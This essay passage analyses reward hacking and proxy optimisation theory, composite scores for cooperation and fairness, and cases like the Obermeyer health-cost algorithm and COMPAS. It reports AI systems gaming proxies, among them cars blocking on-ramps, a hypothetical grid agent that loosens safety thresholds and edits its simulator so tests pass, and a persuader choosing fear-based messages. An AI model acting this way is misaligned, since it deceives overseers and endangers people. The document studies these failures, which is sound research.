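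Optimisation can fall short of the best state and still improve on the starting one, as the start at (2, 2) shows. Neth therefore proposes a stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, which compares the outcome with the present state. It holds if some unmentioned feature is now above its floor and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present state. Full optimisation must then leave people worse off than they started. In the example, no state without beauty has a goal value above 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for any start with some beauty and a goal value above 4.25, which includes (3, 3) but not (2, 2).

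Actual Balance also requires less information about the goal, since people need only rank the relevant states as better or worse, without saying by how much. Compactness depends on the numerical values the goal assigns to those states, so it failed when Neth rescaled the goal without changing the ranking.

Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the goal's highest possible value minus its value after the proxy is fully optimised, which in the example is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. *Actual proxy loss* is the goal's present value minus that same final value. It is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, starting from (2, 2). A department choosing between a publication count and an expert review needs to compare the ideal loss with the cost of the review, while one choosing between the count and changing nothing needs the actual loss.

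Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so eliminating something important would be worse than the status quo. This is easy to accept for research, since few people would trade a working department for one that publishes any number of insignificant papers. But accepting the condition comes close to accepting the conclusion, because the end state is then worse than the present by assumption, and the theorem adds only that full optimisation reaches it. Disagreement is more likely to be about whether anyone optimises that far.

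The degree of optimisation matters for one of Neth's broader conclusions, that decision procedures based on maximising a metric, such as cost-benefit analysis, are often self-defeating in the long run. An agency that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose among four road schemes is far from full optimisation, while one that has redesigned every programme around the same metric for thirty years may be much closer.

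### Why safe proxies are rare

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether improving a proxy could ever make the goal worse. They compare *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies that it and the goal rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it can never lower the goal.

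Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits a room. It ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen, which the owner values equally, but it never reverses the owner's preferences. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

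A proxy that covers all the rooms can also fail. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the number of clean rooms is an unhackable proxy. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the other two rooms gives a higher count than cleaning only the kitchen, even though together they are worth only 2.5.

These proxies are safe only because the robot has just eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else scores 0.5 on the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom, and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1, so the proxy, which was unhackable with eight policies, now ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

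Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If a robot can adjust those frequencies slightly in every direction, and the proxy and the goal don't increase fastest in the same direction, some small adjustment raises the proxy and lowers the goal. So on any set of policies that allows such adjustments, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the goal does, if it rates them all the same, which makes it useless, or if the goal rates them all the same. Considering only policies that are nearly the best by the proxy doesn't help, because they also leave room for small adjustments.

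For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies that differ from the goal nearly always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in this second theorem, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. For example, if there are only two policies and the goal ranks them differently, a proxy can only rank them the same way as the goal, the opposite way, or equally. The paper also studies agents that have the right reward but a mistaken model of the world. They face a similar problem, and even a finite list of policies does not guarantee them a useful model that never reverses the ranking.

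Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of hackability is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the ranking of even one pair of policies, including a pair where training would never lead from one policy to the other. A robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, and this possibility would count against the proxy. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In Neth's example, happiness is a hackable proxy, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) still gains by maximising it.

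### Proxies that correlate with the goal

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a less demanding definition of reward hacking. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and call a proxy *r*-correlated if it has a positive correlation *r* with the goal across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy. This resembles a positive actual proxy loss in Neth's terms, with the base policy as the starting point. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes the definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

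In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars tried to improve the flow of traffic among human drivers. The goal was to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed, which correlates well with the goal in normal traffic. But the cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so the correlation in normal traffic gave no evidence of what would happen if cars did.

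Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how badly such a proxy can mislead:

goal gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)).

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far behaviour has moved from the base policy. It is calculated by averaging how many times likelier each situation and action has become, weighted by how often it occurs under the new policy, and then subtracting 1. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 0.9. If χ² is 1, the goal has risen by at least 0.375. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the formula guarantees only that any fall in the goal is at most 0.375.

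χ² divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare, extreme behaviour. In the earlier example, where a one-in-a-trillion output became a one-in-100,000 output, KL divergence barely rose, but χ² divergence would rise by about 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with a penalty on χ² and compared them with policies trained on the proxy alone. In the language-model experiment, they used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the goal.

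| Setting | Goal value, base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Unrestricted training did worse than the base policy in all five settings, while training with the penalty did better than the base policy in all five. Laidlaw and colleagues chose these settings because they expected reward hacking there, so the table does not show how common it is. The last column shows results at the best of several penalty strengths. A developer who cannot measure the goal could not pick the best strength this way, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that the χ² penalty worked reasonably well over a fairly wide range of strengths.

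The formula can rule out harm, but it can't guarantee improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. The formula also requires knowing *r*, which means measuring the goal on at least a sample of the base policy's behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a more cautious method that also requires *r*. It trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst goal that has that correlation with the proxy.

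### How much a safe proxy would need to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* presents a "Goldilocks' Law" about limited capability and also estimates how much information about the goal a proxy must contain to be safe for a very capable agent. It considers fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about. Its argument doesn't depend on the proxy leaving out a feature, because a proxy that covers every feature can still score many outcomes wrongly.

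The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two outcomes. In the first, a robot acts without knowing anything about the world or the goal, and probably falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot skilfully pursues an arbitrary objective, and may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The paper assumes that the second outcome is typically far worse.

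In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let *q* be the share of outcomes that are safe, *v* the required probability of a safe result, and *p* the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The proxy must then contain at least

(1/*p*) × D(*v*‖*q*)

bits of information about the goal. D(*v*‖*q*) is the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands on "safe" with probability *v* and one with probability *q*. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*p* reflects the need for alternatives. If only one outcome in a million is achievable, a proxy that identifies a single safe outcome is almost no help, and it would take a list of about a million to expect one that the agent can reach.

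The paper applies this to a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The designers could patch either trick once they knew about it, but the paper argues there are too many possible tricks to exclude in advance. It suggests that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes specified.

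That estimate depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. The formula gives the number of bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. If one outcome in a million is safe and the required probability is one half, D is about 9 bits. Multiplying this by a billion gives roughly 1.1 gigabytes, which is easily feasible. This is only a lower bound, so a safe proxy might need much more. But the bound itself is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than one in a million, or particular outcomes are much harder to achieve than one in a billion.

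The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. In practice, someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. The paper partly relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group all have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The paper argues that the requirement remains huge because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. This is plausible for narrow groups, but if one group were as broad as "the grid keeps running safely", a capable agent could nearly always reach it, and the factor 1/*p* would shrink to about 1.

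### Speed, uncertainty and strategic behaviour

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and Neth's conditions describe where optimisation ends, but not how long it takes to get there. On the route from (3, 3) in Neth's example, the goal stays at or above its starting value until the proxy has made 80% of its total gain. An organisation that improves its proxy slowly might never reach the harmful part of such a route, while a training process that searches quickly might pass through the beneficial part before anyone checks. Neth says that short-run results would need stronger assumptions about the process, and considers changing the proxy over time or stopping early as ways to avoid the end state. The formula for correlated proxies is more useful for the short run because it applies at any stage of optimisation.

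The basic model contains no uncertainty. Neth suggests treating each feature as an expected value, so that the same theorem applies to risky choices. The goal would then depend only on the average of each feature. A policy that causes a power cut and a hospital closure in the same week would count as no worse than one that causes them in different years, as long as each event was equally likely under both policies.

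Finally, only the optimiser acts in the model. In a real organisation, staff may resist a metric, rivals may exploit it, and events that nobody controls may affect the goal regardless of the metric. Some of this could prevent the worst outcome, since an optimiser without full control may be unable to reduce every feature the metric omits to its minimum. A university's researchers might keep doing careful work because they care about it, whatever the department counts. But outside events make harm harder to trace. If the department's research declines after it adopts a publication count, the cause may be the metric or a budget cut in the same year.

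## How composite scores for cooperation, fairness and ethics are built

If a measure does harm because of what it omits, an obvious repair is to add what is missing. A developer who worries that a cooperation score ignores fairness can measure fairness too and combine the two into a composite score. Governments and international organisations have long used such composites to compare countries, and a 2006 review listed more than 160. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by statisticians at the OECD and the European Commission. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has since built many of the handbook's recommendations into a software tool.

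The handbook has ten steps. The builders define what they want to measure, select components, fill gaps in the data, study how the components correlate, put them on a common scale, then weight and combine them. They then test how much the score depends on these choices, break it down into its components, compare it with other indicators, and present the score. The choices of components, scale, weights and combining rule determine the score.

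One composite score is easier to take in than twenty separate measures, and averaging can reduce error. If four measures of the same quality have independent errors of equal size, their average has a quarter of the error variance of a single measure. This would help the bank choosing a credit model as much as quadrupling its samples. The benefit shrinks if the measures share their errors. The handbook also warns that a composite can hide serious failings in one component behind good results in the others.

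### Choosing the components

The handbook recommends starting from what people want to measure, not from the data they have. An innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products mixes a country's inputs with its outputs. If the index is meant to show how well the country innovates, only the products should count. A fairness score that credited a company for both running bias training and treating applicants equally would have the same defect.

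When two components of a composite score measure nearly the same thing, the score counts it twice. In an index of how ready countries were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. That correlation alone doesn't justify dropping one of them, because having a website might indicate something that using the internet does not. The handbook therefore advises index builders to consider what the components mean as well as how they correlate.

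### Scales and weights

Suppose a developer has tested three trading agents for cooperation and fairness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | Cooperation | Fairness | Average | Average with 80% weight on fairness | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

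Agent A has the highest plain average. But cooperation varies twice as much as fairness among these agents, so it has more influence on the ranking. Many builders would first rescale both components to the same range with *min-max scaling*, which gives the worst candidate on each component 0 and the best 1. Agent A then has 1 for cooperation and 0 for fairness, C has the reverse, and both average 0.50. Agent B averages 0.56, so it now ranks first.

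If a fourth agent is added with a cooperation score of 0.60 and a fairness score of 0, A returns to first place. Nobody would choose the new agent, but it lowers the bottom of the fairness scale, so A's rescaled fairness rises from 0 to 0.67 and A's average rises to 0.83, against B's 0.73. The handbook warns about this sort of effect, noting that extreme values can become "unintended benchmarks".

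Changing the weights can reverse the ranking, from A, B, C with equal weights to C, B, A with 80% of the weight on fairness. The developer could give fairness that 80% unintentionally by measuring it in four similar ways and cooperation in one, then weighting all five measures equally. The handbook calls all weights "essentially value judgements", which includes the equal weights that most composites use, even though these can look neutral.

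Real rankings also change with the weights. The handbook tests the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, on 23 countries. South Korea came fifth with equal weights and second with weights derived from experts' comparisons of the indicators. The experts' weights favoured technology exports and science enrolment. Norway came twelfth with equal weights, sixteenth with the experts' weights, and fifth under a method that gives each country the weights that suit it best.

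A weight in a weighted sum sets the rate at which one component can be traded for another, though people usually think of it as the component's importance. With equal weights, a 0.1 loss in fairness still raises the total score if cooperation gains more than 0.1, however unfair the agent already is. Someone who believes fairness and cooperation are equally important may still reject that trade.

### Sum, product or minimum

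The handbook compares two countries with four scores each, 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6. Both sets sum to 24, but their *geometric means*, the fourth root of the product of the four scores, are 2.14 and 6. With equal weights, ranking by the geometric mean is the same as ranking by the product, so both rules favour balanced candidates. Ranking by the minimum goes further and counts only the worst component. In the table of trading agents, agent A ranks first by the average, B by the product and C by the minimum.

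The choice of rule matters more once someone optimises the score. If the first country raises one of its low scores by 1, its geometric mean rises by 19%, while the same improvement raises the second country's by only 4%. The sum rises by 1 in both cases. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort, and a point of cooperation takes one unit while a point of fairness takes two. To maximise the sum, the developer puts all ten units into cooperation and scores 10 for cooperation and 0 for fairness. To maximise the product, the developer splits the effort equally and scores 5 and 2.5. Maximising the minimum gives 3.3 for each.

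Multiplying a composite score's components, or taking their minimum, can stop an optimiser from abandoning any one of them, but neither method protects something the score leaves out, such as customers' privacy.

A product still lets a gain in one component make up for a loss in another, but in percentages instead of points. The handbook says that neither a sum nor a product is suitable if this should never happen. It suggests comparing candidates in pairs and adding up the weights of the components on which each one does better. This prevents a huge lead on one component from outweighing several small deficits, but it counts a tiny lead as much as a huge one. It can also produce a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Taking the lowest component score allows no compensation at all, but it makes sense only if 0.6 for fairness is as good as 0.6 for cooperation. The handbook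 cites a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow and concludes that no perfect rule exists.

The rule for combining indicators can matter as much as their weights. South Korea fell from fifth to sixteenth in the technology index when the handbook's statisticians replaced the sum with a geometric mean. The country had many patents but very low figures for internet use and royalties, which probably explains the fall.

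### The Ethical Cooperation Score

In March 2026 de Curtò and de Zarzà proposed a product for judging whether cooperation is ethical as well as frequent. Their Ethical Cooperation Score is

*C* × *A* × *I* × *F*,

where *C* is the share of agents that cooperate, *A* is how much autonomy they keep, *I* is the integrity of the information that reaches them, and *F* is how evenly the persuasion affects well-connected and peripheral agents. Each runs from 0 to 1.

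They tested it in the simulation that illustrated causal failure earlier, in which a language model tries to persuade a network of 80 simulated agents to cooperate. A run lasts 100 steps. Every ten steps the model proposes a way of persuading the agents, and the program adds variants, some of them deliberately manipulative, to make six candidates. The experiment compares three regimes:

- **Unconstrained:** the persuader uses whichever candidate it expects to raise cooperation most. In the main run this was a fear-based message all ten times.
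- **Filter only:** the program rejects messages that use fear, make exaggerated or misleading claims, or exceed a limit on intensity. The persuader uses the most intense of the rest.
- **Governed:** the program applies the same filter, then chooses by weighing the expected cooperation against the risk of manipulation and the pressure on autonomy. It also cuts the dose of each message by 30% and makes exposure fade faster.

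The table gives averages over the last fifteen steps of the main run. The final two rows apply other rules to the same components.

| | Governed | Filter only | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.873 |
| Autonomy | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.867 |
| Integrity | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Fairness | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.888 |
| **Ethical Cooperation Score (product)** | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.645 |
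| Average | 0.933 | 0.929 | 0.897 |
| Minimum | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.867 |

The unconstrained regime has the most cooperation but the lowest composite score. De Curtò and de Zarzà repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which vary the chance events in the simulation. The governed regime had an average score of 0.737 and cooperation of 0.761, while the unconstrained regime had an average score of 0.650 and cooperation of 0.860. The gap between these two regimes is much larger than the variation between seeds, but the gap between the governed and filter-only regimes is not, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one of those to the other.

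De Curtò and de Zarzà multiply the four components rather than adding them because they consider them "non-substitutable". The components guard against different failures, including agents that comply under pressure, corrupted information and unequal treatment. They argue that any one of these failures should collapse the whole score, which would not happen with a sum. For example, multiplying cooperation of 0.90 by autonomy of 0.70 gives 0.63, while multiplying cooperation of 0.77 by autonomy of 0.98 gives 0.75.

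### What the product allows

The argument is right when a component is 0, because the product is then also 0, whereas an average could still be 0.75. Away from zero, a gain in one component can readily offset a loss in another. An 11% gain in cooperation cancels a 10% loss in autonomy, since 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. If the numbers in the example are changed slightly, to 0.95 for cooperation and 0.80 for autonomy, the score is 0.76, which is higher than the supposedly more ethical 0.75.

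This exchange occurred in the experiment. The unconstrained regime's extra cooperation almost exactly offset its lost autonomy, since cooperation times autonomy is 0.757 there and 0.758 in the governed regime. In the five-seed averages, it more than offset the loss, with products of 0.767 in the unconstrained regime and 0.753 in the governed one. The governed regime's lead therefore depends on integrity and fairness. It also depends on the equal weights. In a weighted product, where each component's weight is its exponent, the unconstrained regime would come first in the main run if cooperation had a little more than two and a half times the weight of each other component.

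A plain average produces the same ranking as the product, so this experiment doesn't show that a product was needed. The minimum, which does prevent a high score on one component from making up for a low score on another, ranks the unconstrained regime first, because cooperation is the lowest component in the other two. This ranking is not a good argument for fear-based messages, because the four scales are not comparable. A score of 0.77 for cooperation may be quite acceptable while 0.87 for autonomy is not. Someone who thinks autonomy should never be traded away could set a floor for it, say 0.95, and compare cooperation only among the regimes that meet it. The filter-only regime would then rank first.

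Autonomy could not have collapsed the score anyway. De Curtò and de Zarzà define it as

*A* = 1 − 0.18*q*,

where *q* is the average of each agent's exposure to persuasion multiplied by its susceptibility. The simulation caps exposure at 5, and average susceptibility is 0.55. Even if every agent were at the cap, *q* would be about 2.75 and autonomy would still be about 0.5. The 0.18 therefore works as a hidden weight, and the paper gives no evidence that it matches how much autonomy people lose when someone tries to persuade them.

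### Is the score an independent check?

The governed regime weakens messages and makes exposure fade faster, which directly lowers *q*. Autonomy is calculated from *q*, so it has to rise. The governed regime's high autonomy score confirms that the program reduced exposure as designed, but it isn't separate evidence that the agents were freer. The formula also ignores what the messages contain, so a given exposure to facts reduces autonomy as much as the same exposure to threats.

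De Curtò and de Zarzà attribute the decline in fairness under the unconstrained regime to the gap in exposure between well-connected and peripheral agents, so exposure counts at least twice in the score. The score still summarises, under stated assumptions, what each regime did to the simulated agents, but it isn't a held-out outcome measure because its errors come from the same assumptions as the simulation.

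### When persuasion raises the score

De Curtò and de Zarzà used the score to compare regimes and did not optimise it directly. Their formulas can illustrate what would happen if someone did. Assume that all agents are identical and that integrity and fairness stay at 1. The score is then

σ(−0.25 + 2.1*p* + 0.85*q*) × (1 − 0.18*q*),

where *p* is the agents' disposition to help and σ, as before, turns any number into a probability. Persuasion raises the first factor, cooperation, and lowers the second, autonomy. The score peaks where a small increase in *q* raises cooperation by the same percentage as it lowers autonomy, which happens when

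0.85(1 − *C*) = 0.18/(1 − 0.18*q*).

The average agent starts with a disposition of 0.42. The governed regime's final figures imply a disposition of about 0.66, so the table shows both.

| Persuasion *q* | Autonomy | Score at disposition 0.42 | Score at disposition 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.653 | 0.757 |
| 0.08 (about the governed level) | 0.99 | 0.659 | 0.758 |
| 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.664 | 0.759 |
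| 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.676 | 0.747 |
| 0.74 (about the unconstrained level) | 0.87 | 0.675 | 0.740 |
| 1.50 | 0.73 | 0.636 | 0.670 |

At a disposition of 0.42, the score peaks near *q* = 0.62, where autonomy has fallen to 0.89, and the unconstrained level of persuasion scores higher than the governed level. At 0.66, the peak is near *q* = 0.17, where autonomy is 0.97, and the governed level scores higher. A persuader maximising the score would stop persuading altogether only if the agents cooperated about 79% of the time without it. The less willing people are to cooperate, the more pressure it takes to maximise the score, even though the score is meant to protect autonomy.

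The illustration exaggerates the problem in one respect, because heavy persuasion also reduced integrity and fairness in the simulation, so the full score would usually peak at a lower *q*. The differences near the peaks are also small, especially at a disposition of 0.66, where some persuasion is barely better than none. Still, the product can increase when persuasion raises cooperation but lowers autonomy. Whether it does depends on the population and on the 0.18.

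### The same score with different components

De Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate (2026), in *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the product but changed how they measured its components. Their 30 agents are partly language models, which read each message and report how far it moves them towards or away from cooperating. Autonomy is now 1 minus 0.35 times the rate at which messages persuade agents, minus 0.15 times the rate at which messages backfire.

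This reversed the result for autonomy. The unconstrained regime now scores higher than the governed one, by 0.856 to 0.728 in the main run, and it also scored higher across five seeds. De Curtò and colleagues call this an "autonomy paradox" and attribute it to agents resisting manipulative messages more forcefully. Much of the gap comes from the formula, which lowers an agent's autonomy score when a message persuades it. The main run's figures imply that messages persuaded agents about 64% of the time in the governed regime and 23% in the unconstrained one. An agent that changes its mind after reading an accurate message also loses autonomy under this definition, although most people would consider that a good use of autonomy.

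The governed regime still scores higher, at 0.176 against 0, because of integrity. A message gets an integrity of 1 if its claims are factual, 0.2 if they are exaggerated and 0 if they are misleading. The governed filter rejects exaggerated and misleading claims, so every message it passes has an integrity of 1. The unconstrained persuader nearly always chose misleading claims.

De Curtò and colleagues checked whether their result depended on using a product. They recalculated the governed regime's lead under other rules, using the data from all five seeds.

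| Rule | Governed lead over unconstrained |
|---|---|
| Product | +0.153 |
| Average | +0.210 |
| Product without integrity | −0.012 |

The choice of components decides the outcome here, and the rule for combining them hardly matters. De Curtò and colleagues reply that leaving out integrity would mean treating honesty as ethically irrelevant, which is a fair reason to include it. But a filter that removes misleading claims will always do well on a component that counts them, so its lead shows that the filter works as designed but shows little about whether the agents are better off.

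### Composites as training targets

Researchers had optimised a product of this kind directly several years earlier. *The AI Economist* (2020) describes a simulated economy in which one learning system sets taxes while others act as the people who pay them. It measures how well a policy balances equality and productivity by multiplying the two. Compared with a free market, the system's taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. If those averages can be multiplied, the product rose by about 31%. It would have risen just as much if productivity had gone up by 47% and equality had gone down by 11%.

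A second paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), trained the tax-setter on this product and, separately, on a *utilitarian* objective that adds up people's well-being and gives more weight to those with lower incomes. It also tested two conventional systems, the US federal tax schedule and one based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Of these two, the Saez taxes always scored higher on the utilitarian objective, while the federal schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity. The learned taxes scored highest on whichever objective they were trained on. This is good evidence that the training worked, but it can't show which objective is closer to what a society wants.

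A more recent case is a weighted sum. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, searched for the best "constitution", a list of written rules, for six language-model agents in a small grid world. The agents form two teams and gather materials for two building projects over 40 turns. Every ten turns an "Overseer" removes the agent that has contributed least. The search kept the constitutions with the highest score on

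0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict,

with anything below zero counted as zero. A language model then rewrote the rules and the process repeated, for up to 30 rounds.

| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score | Share of actions spent communicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 | 54.7% |
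| Evolved by the search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 | 0.9% |

The search more than doubled the score of the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules. The score combines productivity, survival and conflict, but the whole gain came from productivity. Survival has 30% of the weight, yet it was the same under all three constitutions. The Overseer always removes four of the six agents, so survival cannot exceed a third, and all three reached that limit. Conflict was already zero under the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules, so it could not improve.

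Kumar and colleagues tried 27 sets of weights and found that the evolved constitution always scored higher than the "helpful, harmless, honest" one. The evolved constitution is better on productivity and equal on the other two components, so it was bound to win with any positive weight on productivity. Varying the weights can show whether a ranking depends on the weights chosen, but not whether the score is missing a component.

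Communication, which the score does not count, almost disappeared. Kumar and colleagues argue that this is an improvement, because agents that follow predictable rules don't need to discuss their plans and each message uses up a turn. That is plausible in this game, but people working with agents whose rules were written this way might need the messages to follow what the agents were doing.

The score also omits part of Kumar and colleagues' own definition of success, and this omission is harder to defend. They count a society as successful only if it completes both projects and each team has at least one survivor. The score gives partial credit for unfinished projects and counts survivors regardless of team. A constitution could therefore reach nearly the maximum score with both survivors on the same team, which is a failure under their definition.

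## What happened when fairness, cooperation and corporate ethics were scored

The composite scores for simulated agents used the same formulas as the simulations, so nobody could check them against anything else. For hospitals, banks, markets and investment funds, researchers can compare a score with separate records, such as diagnoses, loan defaults, prices and legal penalties. They have found that some measures were poor before anyone optimised them, and that others diverged from their goals because they were optimised.

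### Health costs as a measure of health need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, using a large academic hospital's data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

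The software used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year, and it did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software treated Black and White patients alike when judged by cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the hospital's diagnoses and laboratory results showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Across scores, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

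This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors. They simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

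They also trained three new models in the same way on three different targets, and tested them on patients left out of the training.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
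| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict all the outcomes reasonably well, and a developer could defend any of the targets, but the Black share of the selected group nearly doubles from the first model to the last.

Cost was a poor measure of need before anyone trained a model to predict it, so this is a failure of construct validity, like the stroke records that mostly identified people who use a lot of health care. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed the problem and might have made it worse. Black patients made up 14.1% of those selected by the cost model fitted to the hospital's own patients, compared with 17.7% for the commercial software, although the two figures come from different samples.

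The case for using cost was that the programmes aim partly to save money, sicker patients cost more on average, and the Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to compare the ten leading products. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this was reasonable, but point out that the programmes mainly prevent medical crises and don't reduce costs overall.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the target with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758. The composite target helped because one of its components was closer to the goal.

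Doctors' judgement corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. The count of illnesses is also an imperfect check, because it includes only diagnosed illnesses. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count misses more of their illnesses and the true gap is larger.

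### Fairness criteria that cannot all be met

Courts in parts of the United States use software called COMPAS to help judge whether defendants are likely to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which developed the software, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups, since about six in ten people who received one in each group did reoffend.

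Both descriptions were accurate. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *t* the share of those reoffenders whom the software flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders whom it flags by mistake must then be

(*p*/(1 − *p*)) × ((1 − *v*)/*v*) × *t*.

If two groups have the same *v* and *t* but different *p*, their false alarm rates must differ. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score that means the same thing in each group can treat reoffenders alike across groups, and non-reoffenders alike across groups, only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

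The weights in a composite fairness score determine how it resolves this conflict. The example below uses invented numbers, with 1,000 people in each group. The last column shows the effect of changing the software to flag more people in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 160 | 240 |
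| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 27% | 40% |

Suppose the composite score is the average of the gaps between the groups in the last two rows, so lower is better. The change lowers it from 6.7 percentage points to 5.0. The developer has improved the score by wrongly flagging 80 more people in group B, without catching any more reoffenders or helping anyone in group A. If the first gap had more than 57% of the weight, the change would make the score worse.

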